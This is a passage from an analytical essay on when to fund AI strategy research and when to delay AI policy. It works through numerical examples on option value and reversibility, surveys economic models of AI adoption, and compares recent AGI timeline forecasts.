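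In the model, the cumulative value of work on a level follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases. Progress is slow at first, partly because the level above is still unclear and partly because the problems are vague and tangled. Answers from above can clarify the level above, but somebody still has to disentangle the problems. In the middle phase, each success suggests several new questions, researchers can recognise irrelevant ones in advance, and value grows exponentially for a while. Later, the big questions are either solved or look hopeless, and further effort does more good one level down. The three therefore proposed a rule of thumb, to work at "the highest level that is most sensitive to new information", but they did not want everyone to move there at once. They thought some moral philosophers should continue with moral philosophy because they are good at it, and some people should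 already be trying out tactics.

They gave no equation, but a standard S-curve shows what the model implies. Let x be the effort spent so far, in whatever units are convenient, and let the cumulative value be

V(x) = 100 / (1 + e^(5 − x)).

| Effort so far | Cumulative value | Gain from one more unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
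| 7 | 88.1 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 98.2 | 1.1 |

The top row has the most uncertainty and the most left to discover, yet the next unit of effort gains only 1.1 there, compared with 23.1 in the middle of the curve. So even though people know almost nothing about AI strategy, a little research may not teach them much. Rozendal and colleagues come close to overlooking this when they argue that strategic uncertainty "implies that there is valuable information to be gained", although in their own model a field can be so confused that the next year of work gains hardly anything.

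Early research can still be worth funding, but this depends mostly on whether others will continue it. On this curve the final value depends only on the total effort, so a funder considering an extra unit at the start should estimate how much work will follow. If other people will put in five units before anyone needs the answer, the extra unit raises the final value from 50 to 73. If they will put in only one, it raises the value from 1.8 to 4.7.

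All of this assumes the curve is right, but nobody has measured it. Rozendal and colleagues inferred its shape from the obstacles and feedback they expected a field to meet, and offered no data from AI strategy or any other subject. Their vertical axis has no unit. They also conceded that a project's value is hard to judge even after it is finished, because its consequences are so hard to trace. It is therefore unclear how anyone would plot the curve for a whole field.

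It is just as easy to imagine returns being highest at the very beginning and falling from then on. Bostrom wrote that hardly anyone had explored the field and that important insights might lie just below the surface, which would produce this pattern. Both this pattern and the S-curve favour strategy research, but they have different implications for a funder after a disappointing first few years. If the easy insights come first, disappointing results are a reason to stop, whereas on the S-curve they are to be expected.

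The rule of thumb has the same difficulty, since people can't easily tell which level is most sensitive to new information until they have tried several. Dafoe had given newcomers different advice, which Rozendal and colleagues quoted in a footnote. He thought people were too unsure of the core problems to look for the most important one, so he told newcomers to get a feel for the research landscape instead. In reply to a reader, Rozendal guessed that Dafoe gave this advice because people who start on anything useful soon find out whether they are good at it, and because it matters little where they begin when there are plenty of easy discoveries. Both reasons sound right for someone choosing a first project, but a funder dividing a budget still needs some view of which level matters most.

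### Are there discoveries left to make?

Max Daniel objected in a comment on the post that the returns might be low because the work was nearly finished. He said he had considered the comment for only one minute, though he had thought about the broader issue for longer. He accepted that research had produced the basic ideas about existential risk, and believed that many more crucial considerations existed. But he suspected that people had already found nearly all of those that this type of research could reliably find. He expected useful new work to look more like executives discussing their company's strategy in a meeting than like Newton inventing mechanics.

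Kristoffersson replied for Convergence that the field needed more of the kind of research that had created it, but that it would have to differ "in some important way" to produce anything new. He didn't say how. Rozendal responded to the comparison with companies by saying that the best company strategies rest on a lot of research by employees and consultants. He added that a company can check its strategy against its profits, while people trying to prevent human extinction have no such check. That is a fair reply to the picture of executives talking in a room. But the lack of feedback is also a problem for Convergence, because researchers then have no reliable way to tell a real insight from a plausible mistake.

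Rozendal and colleagues mostly cited past discoveries as evidence for further ones. Their main examples were the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might each threaten humanity's existence. These changed the priorities of a whole community, but a field can learn only once that AI might be dangerous. They also listed questions whose answers would shift priorities, such as how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse. People already know about those questions, so answering them wouldn't refute Daniel, who was talking about considerations nobody had thought of.

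In 2014, Bostrom had suggested several reasons to expect more discoveries. Billions of people have tried to live a good personal life and learned from the results, but almost nobody has experience of steering the far future. The goal itself is hard to define if the universe might be infinite. Humanity might also be approaching a turning point, close enough to see some of what will matter but too far away to see it clearly. Daniel could accept these first three reasons, since they concern how many considerations exist rather than whether anyone can find them. Only Bostrom's last reason addresses Daniel's doubt. Bostrom thought that people had recently acquired some key tools for exploring these questions and had not yet "run the course" with them, but by 2019 they had had five more years to do so.

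Daniel told Convergence that it could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do it sooner rather than later, but warned that foundational work might need time. A run of important findings would be much stronger evidence against Daniel than a run of poor years would be against Convergence, which could say that the field was still in its slow early phase. In the table, another unit of effort adds the same 1.1 at the bottom of the curve as near the top, so a lack of recent progress alone doesn't show whether the field has barely started or is almost finished.

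It would help more to look at what the research produces. In the early phase, even an unsuccessful project should make the next one easier by defining a term or showing that two questions are the same. Near the end, people mostly return to the same few considerations and rearrange them. Funders could check for this by asking whether researchers outside the original group are taking up the questions and making progress on them, which Flynn's multiplier also requires.

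### How strategy research can do harm

Rozendal and colleagues argued that strategy research is less likely than intervention to cause direct harm. Its recommendations are general and several steps removed from action, so people have more chances to notice an error. That is probably true on average, although good advice can also get lost more easily along the way. They still described several ways the research could make things worse, apart from wasting money and talent.

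Strategy research can uncover dangerous knowledge. Someone who maps the ways in which humanity might destroy itself may find a new one, and publishing it could give ideas to a malicious or careless reader. Publishing a plan can also help people who want to frustrate it. One commenter on the post objected to nearly all public work on strategy, because good research would run into dangerous information and bad research would confuse people. Rozendal answered with two public works that he considered good, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* and a paper on the unilateralist's curse. The curse is the danger that when many well-meaning people could each take some harmful step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits will take it. The commenter replied that such work could be done in private even if the results were published.

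Clarifying a problem helps the field less when it is done in private. The writer Wei Dai, another commenter, had heard that a fair amount of AI strategy discussion was going on in unpublished documents at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. Outsiders can't correct arguments or take up questions they haven't seen. Disentangling a problem in a document that only twenty people can open may still be worth doing, but it won't help the hundreds of researchers Flynn mentions.

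Facts that seem harmless can do damage when rivals learn them. Bostrom's book includes a simple model of a race in which each team decides how much to spend on safety. A team that learns it is behind may cut its precautions to catch up, and teams that learn they are level have a reason to take more risks. A leader who knows its position can afford to be more careful, but in the model this benefit is too small to offset the added risk, so the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This is in tension with the claim in the book's last chapter that more strategic insight is better. Good's theorem doesn't resolve the tension, because it covers one person deciding alone. The race model is very simple, and real developers may respond differently to news of their rivals, but whether an insight helps depends partly on who receives it.

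Bad research can also create confusion. It may mislead important people, and it makes good research harder to find. Strategy researchers should worry most about overstating uncertainty, because careful people are the ones who listen to warnings about acting too soon. If they hold back while less careful people carry on, the research will have helped the less careful people get ahead.

The advocacy group's campaign for a national laboratory shows how much a group can lose when researchers exaggerate uncertainty. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 that the policy would do good. Acting is then worth 64, and a study that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing. Now suppose strategy researchers persuade the group that nobody knows whether the policy would do good and that 0.44 is a fairer figure. The group should then be willing to pay as much as 26 for the same study. If it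 pays 20 and follows the result, it can expect only 60.8 from the campaign, because it will sometimes drop a good policy after a wrong result. After paying for the study, it has 40.8 left of the 64. The researchers who exaggerated the uncertainty may also be the ones who get the contract. They need not be dishonest, since people who spend their days looking for reasons to doubt tend to find some.

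### Uncertainty, tractability and someone to use the answer

Clarifying the problem first makes sense only when uncertainty is large and a plausible answer would change what somebody does. This is often true when people doubt whether a policy helps or harms, but usually not when they doubt only whether it is good or excellent, unless the money has a better use elsewhere. The people involved also need to agree roughly on what they want. If two funders disagree about whether slower AI progress would be worth the lost medical advances, a better forecast of that progress may not reduce their disagreement.

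The questions must also be tractable. In an interview quoted in *Superintelligence 29*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared trying to prevent AI from turning evil with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a real problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively. A member of the reading group found this fairly reasonable for technical work at the time, but objected that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to notice, while the point at which people could start making progress on AI risk might pass without any obvious sign, and might come too late. Small exploratory projects are a sensible response because they can show whether a question has become easier to work on. A large programme needs evidence that its questions are tractable as well as important.

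Finally, someone has to be able and willing to use the answer. Rozendal and colleagues admitted that there might already be enough good strategic advice, with too few people acting on it. In that case, the money would do more good if spent on lobbying or on gaining influence for people who make good decisions. Bostrom similarly worried that AI developers who have spent years and millions of dollars on a design may look for reasons to ignore the news that a completely different approach would be somewhat safer. This is partly why he paired analysis with capacity building. One of Flynn's reviewers pointed out that each can delay the other, because the field needed new institutions to house its strategy work but couldn't know which ones to build until it had answered more of the basic questions.

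The probabilities of meeting these requirements multiply, so moderate doubts about each can make a project not worth doing. At the original probability of 0.6, the study of the national laboratory was worth 13.6 to the advocacy group, well above its cost of 5. That assumed the researchers were certain to reach a result and the group was certain to follow it. If each of those has only an even chance, and the group otherwise campaigns as it would have done anyway, the study is worth 3.4, which is less than it costs. The group should then start its campaign without the study, unless someone can first make the question easier or get the group to commit to following the result.

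## When is it right to hold off an action until more is known?

The calculations so far have treated a study as if it took no time. A study of the national laboratory might take a year or two, and if the advocacy group waits for it, the laboratory does neither good nor harm in the meantime. The group therefore has to decide both whether to pay for the study and what to do until it is finished.

Suppose the campaign would succeed at once, and that 20% of the laboratory's payoff, good or bad, would come before the report and 80% after it. The study will report whether or not the laboratory exists. As before, the policy is worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −80 otherwise, and the study is right 80% of the time. Leaving the study's cost aside, the group's choices compare as follows:

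- If the group acts and can never undo the policy, the report comes too late to matter, and acting is worth 28.
- If the group waits, it loses the first fifth of the payoff but can use the report for the rest. Deciding with the study's help was worth 41.6 when the whole payoff was at stake, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 41.6, or about 33.3.
- If the group acts now and can cancel the policy for free after a bad report, it gets 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 41.6, or about 38.9.

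So the group should wait if the policy is irrevocable and go ahead if it is freely reversible, even though its opinion of the policy is the same in both cases.

### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out when to delay an action by studying the development of wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that people could develop now or later but could not then restore. If people expect to learn more about the land's value in its natural state, leaving it alone for now has a benefit that they miss if they only compare today's expected values. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

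Economists call the benefit of waiting to learn more quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea of option value, which depends on people disliking risk. In Arrow and Fisher's model, even a decision-maker who cares only about expected value has a reason to wait.

In the example, waiting without any study would be worth 0.8 × 28 = 22.4. Waiting with the study is worth 33.3, so the quasi-option value is 10.9. If the group ignored the chance to learn, it would compare 28 for acting now with 22.4 for waiting, and act at once. It can correct this mistake by subtracting 10.9 from the value of any irrevocable action to account for the lost chance to learn. That reduces the value of acting to 17.1, which is less than 22.4, so the group waits.

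The group's total gain from being able to wait is smaller, at 5.3, because waiting also forgoes 5.6 in early payoff. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning on condition that one preserves the choice, from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised for business investment. The latter is the net value of preserving the choice when one can learn, here 5.3. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the whole decision, though the value of information sets a bound on it. With these payoffs, the value of information is a lower bound. The study adds only 5.3 to the whole decision, since without it the group would have acted at once and got 28.

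Whether the policy can be reversed affects how much the group should pay for a study. When a study took no time, the group gained 8.6 by commissioning one that cost 5. If the study takes this long and the policy is irrevocable, the gain is only 0.3. If the policy is freely reversible, the study is worth 10.9 again, and the gain is 5.9. When a policy is easy to reverse, the group therefore has reason both to act sooner and to keep studying.

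At a starting probability of 0.8, this study could not change the decision, so the quasi-option value is zero and waiting only loses a fifth of the payoff. Even at 0.6, waiting is better than acting irrevocably only if less than about a third of the payoff comes before the report.

### What it costs to undo a policy

Most policies can be undone, but only at a loss. If cancelling causes a loss of c, the group bears it only after an unfavourable report, which has a probability of 0.44. Acting first is then worth 38.9 − 0.44c, which is better than waiting as long as c is less than about 12.7. That threshold is nearly half of the policy's expected value.

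Sometimes the group is unsure whether it could get the policy cancelled. Suppose cancelling costs nothing, but the government agrees to it only some of the time. Acting before the report arrives is then better if the government would cancel the policy after a bad report at least about 49% of the time. The group can accept the risk of being stuck with the policy because it is likely to do good while the group waits for the report.

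Cancelling a policy may also leave some of its effects in place. If founding the laboratory makes rival governments start a race, they may not stop when the laboratory closes. If closing it after an unfavourable report removes only half of the later harm, acting first is worth about 28.6, compared with 33.3 for waiting. Acting first is justified only if closure removes at least about 73% of the later harm. The group should therefore ask which effects would remain after a repeal before relying on one.

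Acting is the better choice with these figures partly because the policy already looks good. If the starting probability were 0.3, the first fifth of the payoff would be worth −5.2 in expectation. The group should then wait even if it could reverse the policy for free, because the report will arrive whether or not it acts, and running the policy until then would be harmful in expectation.

### When waiting is hard to undo as well

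In Arrow and Fisher's example, the land stays available while people learn about it. In climate policy, waiting can also have permanent effects. A government that expects to learn more about climate damage may want to emit less today, in case the damage turns out to be severe and permanent. But it may also want to spend less on pollution control, because it can't recover money spent on new power plants if the damage turns out to be slight. Both arguments are versions of Arrow and Fisher's, but they support opposite policies. Kolstad (1996) studied this conflict in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*.

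Economists therefore had to ask when the prospect of learning favours caution about emissions. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the early results covered special cases, and he derived conditions that guarantee that the prospect of learning favours caution and others that guarantee the opposite. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither set of conditions. In a working-paper version, they also adapted an existing empirical model and found that, for most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less today.

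This result makes sense because a government can usually make up for past emissions by cutting more deeply later if the news is bad. Past emissions constrain it only if the news is so bad that it would want to undo more of them than it can.

Not all economists accepted that the effect was so limited. Hanemann had noted that some of his conclusions need changing when people choose how much to develop, not just whether to. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argued that the case for delaying an irreversible investment still holds widely for such choices. But a government still has to decide which of its mistakes would be harder to undo.

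Governments face the same problem with AI, because a technology can become harder to remove while they wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools. Once pupils and teachers depend on the models, it may be impossible to withdraw them even if they clearly harm learning. By then the models' makers would also have revenue to defend and money for lobbying.

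Suppose the group is considering a rule to keep such systems out of schools, with the same payoffs as the laboratory. If the group waits, some schools will adopt the systems for good, so a rule passed after the report would achieve only 80% of its later benefit. Waiting is then worth 25.6, less than the 28 from passing an irrevocable rule now. Passing the rule now is better whenever waiting would permanently destroy more than about 14% of the later benefit, so a modest amount of entrenchment can reverse the advice to wait, even for a rule that nobody could repeal.

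### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change its course easily, but they don't yet know which changes to make. By the time its harms are obvious, businesses and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive.

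The dilemma means that a group that waits for information may be unable to use it. More research may bring a better answer at a time when fewer people can act on it. The ability to act declines at different rates for different technologies, and the people involved usually find the rate hard to judge, so they also can't be sure how long a delay is justified.

Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, similarly suggests funding a range of AI designs, including unfashionable ones, so that switching remains possible. Companies and scientists tend to concentrate on a few technical designs, so a regulator who discovers a harm may have no working alternative to steer them towards. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs took priority over safety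 and efficiency in the choice of reactor.

The advocacy group can calculate what such preparation is worth. If undoing the laboratory would cost 20, the group should wait, which has an expected value of 33.3. If better planning, such as temporary staff contracts, cut that cost to 5, the group could act first, with an expected value of 36.7. The group should therefore be willing to pay up to 3.4 for the planning, even though it would neither improve the laboratory nor add to what anyone knows.

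### Flynn's case against early policy

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn reported that people working on AI strategy in 2017 widely agreed they shouldn't propose or act on policy too early. He asked, for example, whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, and whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He thought it best on most such questions "to wait until the overall strategic picture is clear", because early choices are difficult to reverse (path dependence).

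He also doubted that ordinary political instincts were a safe guide. He had heard at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and competition law might be harmful in this area, and that weaker cyber security might be good. Nobody presented these as settled views, but they made him unwilling to rely on rules of thumb that had worked elsewhere.

Flynn made exceptions for a few recommendations that seemed good under almost any view. Governments could fund safety research, commit to the principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. He also suggested, more tentatively, the joint research projects in neutral countries that Brundage had questioned. One of his reviewers thought even this short list might be controversial.

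Flynn advised people to build skills and get into positions of influence while they waited, so that they could move quickly once the direction was clear. This fits the theory well, because the option to act later is valuable only to people who will still be able to act.

Flynn thought that policies are hard to reverse and that little is lost by waiting. The reader who had pointed to China's national AI strategy disputed both points in a long comment under the essay. Delay does direct harm, such as the deaths that occur before a government introduces sanitary standards. Those who act in the meantime also gain influence, so inaction is path-dependent too. The calculations above ignore this by setting the value of doing nothing at 0. If the group's absence during the study lets in a worse policy, with an expected loss of more than 5.3, the group should campaign now, even for an irrevocable laboratory.

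The same reader thought it better to make reversible mistakes early, when they do less damage, but admitted that people may not know which actions are reversible. That uncertainty was a reason to study path dependence. Such research seems worth funding, because its findings would bear on dozens of policies and scholars could draw on the history of laws outside AI.

That history partly supports Flynn. Legislatures can amend laws or give them an expiry date, so that they lapse unless renewed. The 1994 American ban on certain assault weapons ended this way in 2004. But the Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 of its surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date makes a law easier to end, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look hard at the evidence. The group should ask how likely the government is to end the policy after a bad report. By the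 earlier calculation, the group needs that likelihood to be about a half.

Legislators can also leave details to officials, who can change them more quickly. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to add to the list of high-risk uses without a new law. A government can then correct a list that turns out to be too short, though it may still struggle to undo the whole approach.

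Flynn's argument is strong for some policies and weak for others. It fits the national laboratory unusually well, because a laboratory soon has buildings, as well as staff who would fight its closure, and foreign governments may react to it in ways that repeal cannot undo. A requirement that developers report their safety tests would be much easier to undo. Flynn treated most AI policy as if it were like the laboratory, and he offered no evidence about how often governments had reversed comparable laws.

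### Waiting for harms to show themselves

In recent years economists have modeled when society should adopt AI if people are still learning about its harms. The word "delay" can mislead here because it can refer to different groups waiting. Flynn wanted the people who propose policies to wait, whereas in a model the best policy may be for the regulator to act immediately while companies wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to be seriously harmful, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become by then. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

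In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage. In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, all sectors should have switched after about 40 years, but under the model's formula none should switch for roughly the first 18.

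If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the first sectors should start adopting it sooner, after about nine years, but full adoption takes almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology would do more damage in a disaster. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. The abstract of the published 2024 version limits this result to cases where the damage is large.

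Only adopters wait in this model. Companies bear just part of the damage, so without regulation they adopt AI too fast, and the regulator has to restrain them from the start. It could tax AI use at a different rate in each sector, though it would need very detailed information to set the rates. Alternatively, it could let the less dangerous sectors choose freely and keep AI out of the others until a set date. If the regulator waited until the strategic situation was clearer, it would act too late, because some sectors would no longer be able to switch back.

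Acemoglu and Lensman also assumed that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many people use the technology. They did this mostly for simplicity, though they thought it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. They acknowledged that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risks.

Gans shows how much depends on this assumption. In his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering the harm equals the share of society that has adopted it. People therefore learn nothing without using AI, and full adoption would reveal for certain whether it is harmful.

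For example, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also does damage of 3 in each period if it is harmful. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below one third. If adoption is reversible, learning makes full adoption worthwhile up to a probability of about 49%. At 45%, adoption has an expected loss of 0.35 in the first period, but there is a 55% chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 0.9 in the second, an expected gain of about 0.50.

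If society can't reverse adoption, the planner should be more moderate. At a 30% probability of harm, the planner would adopt AI everywhere if there were no learning, but with learning should begin at about 59%. At 35%, the planner would otherwise adopt none, but should now begin at about 46%. Wider use reveals more about the technology but leaves less of society free to benefit from the discovery, and these effects balance best near the middle. (These figures come from the expected-value expressions in Gans's January 2024 draft, since two of the solutions printed there don't follow from them.)

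Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which people find out about harms without adopting the technology, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how learning affects adoption in the first period, compared with a world where nobody expects to learn anything. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimistic planner is one who would not.

| How people learn about harm | If society can reverse adoption | If society cannot reverse adoption |
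|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The row that applies to AI probably depends on the harm. Gans thinks testing before release works well when a product behaves the same in use as in the laboratory, as drugs and building materials do. It works less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. A short classroom trial might find that pupils with AI are less motivated, but miss better teaching methods that take years to develop. The right-hand column matters more for a catastrophe, because learning from experience is little use to people who can't recover from it.

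In the reversible case, Gans favours fast adoption, with the regulator waiting to step in until harm appears. But Gans recommends that the regulator build the capacity to respond before then, for instance through better cyber security and support for people who lose their jobs. A government that does nothing in the first period may be unable to do much in the second, in which case Gans's argument for moving quickly no longer applies.

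In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model beta testing, a limited release from which people can learn. They also assume that the developer expects less harm than the rest of society does. When uncertainty is high, even an unregulated developer will try a system on a limited group first, but the group will be too large because the developer ignores most of the harm to others and underestimates the rest. For example, suppose the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, and the regulator thinks the ratio of a test's future gain to its present loss is half what the developer thinks it is. The regulator will then want a quarter as many testers as the developer does.

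A tax equal to the harm done would normally correct this sort of problem, but it fails here because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. Taxing the expected harm in advance would work if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but the developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator first decide whether to allow release or require a limited test before wider release, and then approve or withdraw the system based on the results.

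In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough by itself, and they favoured combining testing with liability for harm. Their advice has since changed, which is a reason to be cautious about writing any single model into law.

The 2026 version of the paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model that April as an example of the testing the paper had predicted. The release suggests that developers will sometimes hold a system back to learn about it. But it doesn't show whether the test group was small enough, and in the paper's model, an unregulated developer chooses too large a test group.

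Guerreiro and colleagues also describe newer work. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) study user limits that change as evidence comes in, and find them a good policy even when the regulator doesn't know how companies learn. Lian and Schaab (2026) examine regulation when countries compete. Competition matters a great deal for the national laboratory because its main danger is how rivals would react. Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman include rivals in their models.

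None of these models gives much support to Flynn's advice to hold back policy proposals, but they also assume away his main worry, which was that strategists might not know whether a given restriction would help at all. The regulator in these models wants what is best for society and knows that restricting AI reduces the harm from it, so the only uncertainty is how harmful AI is. When strategists don't know whether a restriction would help, an irrevocable law is a poor bet. A temporary limit on uses of AI that would be hard to withdraw later is much easier to defend. It keeps the choice open, as Arrow and Fisher recommended for wild land, provided that the government would lift the limit if the technology turned out to be safe.

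## How does an uncertain deadline change the answer?

Waiting for a study makes sense only if the policy can still help when the study is finished. AI strategists can't be sure of that, because nobody knows when transformative AI will come, or how late a given law could pass and still affect the outcome. This uncertainty makes some work more urgent and gives reasons to delay other work.

### Which work to do early

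The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work does the most good if the danger may be decades away. He compared people to the nearsighted, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn at the end that another part of the problem mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. So, other things being equal, work on a particular risk is worth more the later it is done.

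Ord also described four effects that favour starting early:

- Course setting means finding out whether a movement is heading in the right direction, and turning it if not. The sooner people correct a mistake, the less they put into it.
- Self-improvement covers training, better organisation and political influence. People who gain a lasting skill early have longer to use it.
- Growth comes from investing money or recruiting others. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of work later.
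- Serial depth matters when each stage of a task has to wait for the one before, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra researchers hired at the end can't make up for a late start.

He was least certain about serial depth, since examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord thought that specialist research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while an hour spent on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much now as later. He offered no data for either figure and called them only "quite plausible". He made an exception for early specialist research that helps to set the course, such as by testing whether a risk is credible.

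AI strategy research is largely course setting, so this framework favours doing it early. But strategists also have trouble seeing far ahead. Someone who sorted AI scenarios in 2014 would have had to redo some of that work after the development of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Ord didn't discuss how far this weakens the case for early course setting.

Ord's advice also depended on having plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts that he cited, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and for a subgroup of leading researchers it was 2050. He took this to mean that most of the risk was about 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 10% a year grows nearly 11-fold in 25 years but only 1.6-fold in five, so a short deadline removes most of the benefit of early growth. Ord recommended more course setting, self-improvement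 and growth "over the next decade", which ended in 2024, with specialist work to follow. People who accepted his argument at the time should by now have moved much of their effort to specialist work, unless they think the course is still unsettled.

### A window that may close

The example of the national laboratory shows how a deadline affects the decision to wait. Suppose the advocacy group loses no early benefits by waiting, but its window might close before the study reports. At the original probability of 0.6, acting now is still worth 28, and deciding with the study's help is worth 41.6. If q is the probability that the window closes first, and a policy that comes too late is worth 0, waiting is worth

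(1 − q) × 41.6,

which is more than 28 only if q is below about 33%.

Suppose the study takes five years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the window for acting stays open until transformative AI arrives, waiting is worth 0.8 × 41.6, or about 33.3, and the group should wait. Ord also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, had a median forecast of 2030. On that forecast, the chance of arrival within five years is more than half, so waiting is worth less than 20.8 and the group should act now.

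The two forecasts are for different levels of AI capability. Kokotajlo's was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's was for AI that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's. A system might well meet Kokotajlo's definition some time before it met Ord's, so the different definitions may explain part of the gap between the forecasts.

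The window may also close well before transformative AI arrives, because a legislature has settled the matter or companies have grown too powerful to regulate. If it closes three years earlier, the relevant figure is the chance of transformative AI within eight years. Ord's median was 2038, and interpolating linearly between that and his 1 in 5 estimate gives an eight-year chance of about 33%. At that probability, the group gains nothing by waiting.

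How much a deadline matters depends on how good the policy already looks. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities, with the same payoffs and a study that is right 80% of the time.

| Probability that the world is favourable | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the window stays open | Waiting is better if the chance of closure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0 | 26.7 | 100% |
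| 0.50 | 10 | 32 | 69% |
| 0.60 | 28 | 41.6 | 33% |
| 0.70 | 46 | 51.2 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 64 | 64 | Never better |

In the top row, acting now has an expected value of zero, so the group loses nothing by waiting, however likely the window is to close. A shortage of time justifies skipping the study only if the group already has good reason to think the policy would help.

A short deadline also favours quicker studies. Suppose a six-month study would be right 70% of the time, so that deciding with its help is worth 32.4. Suppose also that the window has the same chance of closing in each year it is still open, and an even chance of closing within four years, roughly as Kokotajlo's median implied. The window then has about a 92% chance of being open after six months, so waiting for the six-month study is worth 29.7, slightly more than acting at once. On Ord's estimate, the six-month study is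 worth 31.7 and the five-year study 33.3. So as the deadline gets nearer, the group should first switch to a faster study, and give up on studying only if the deadline is nearer still.

These figures don't subtract anything for the resources the study uses. If we subtract 5 units for the five-year study, waiting for it is worth only 28.3 on Ord's estimate, practically the same as acting now.

### How far the forecasts disagree

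Most published forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, though forecasters define it differently or not at all. Inc. Russia reported a new estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Tom's Guide covered an interview in which Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, gave his own estimate (*Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Free Press Journal, 2026) also included his definition of AGI. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026) described Cybernews's survey of researchers. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared an investor's annual forecast with one from the expert panel LEAP.

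Two more come from people who follow AI progress full time: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The table lists them all, newest first, and ends with Ord's.

| Date (2026) | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | Legg | AGI, no definition reported | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
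| November | Mowshowitz | AI that can fully automate AI research | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| November | Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| October | Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| October | Nathan Benaich, investor | AGI, no definition | 2027 |
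| October | 103 researchers | At least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% said it already existed, 24% within two years, 19% in three to five years |
| April to May | LEAP panel | Better than top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |
| March | Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 |

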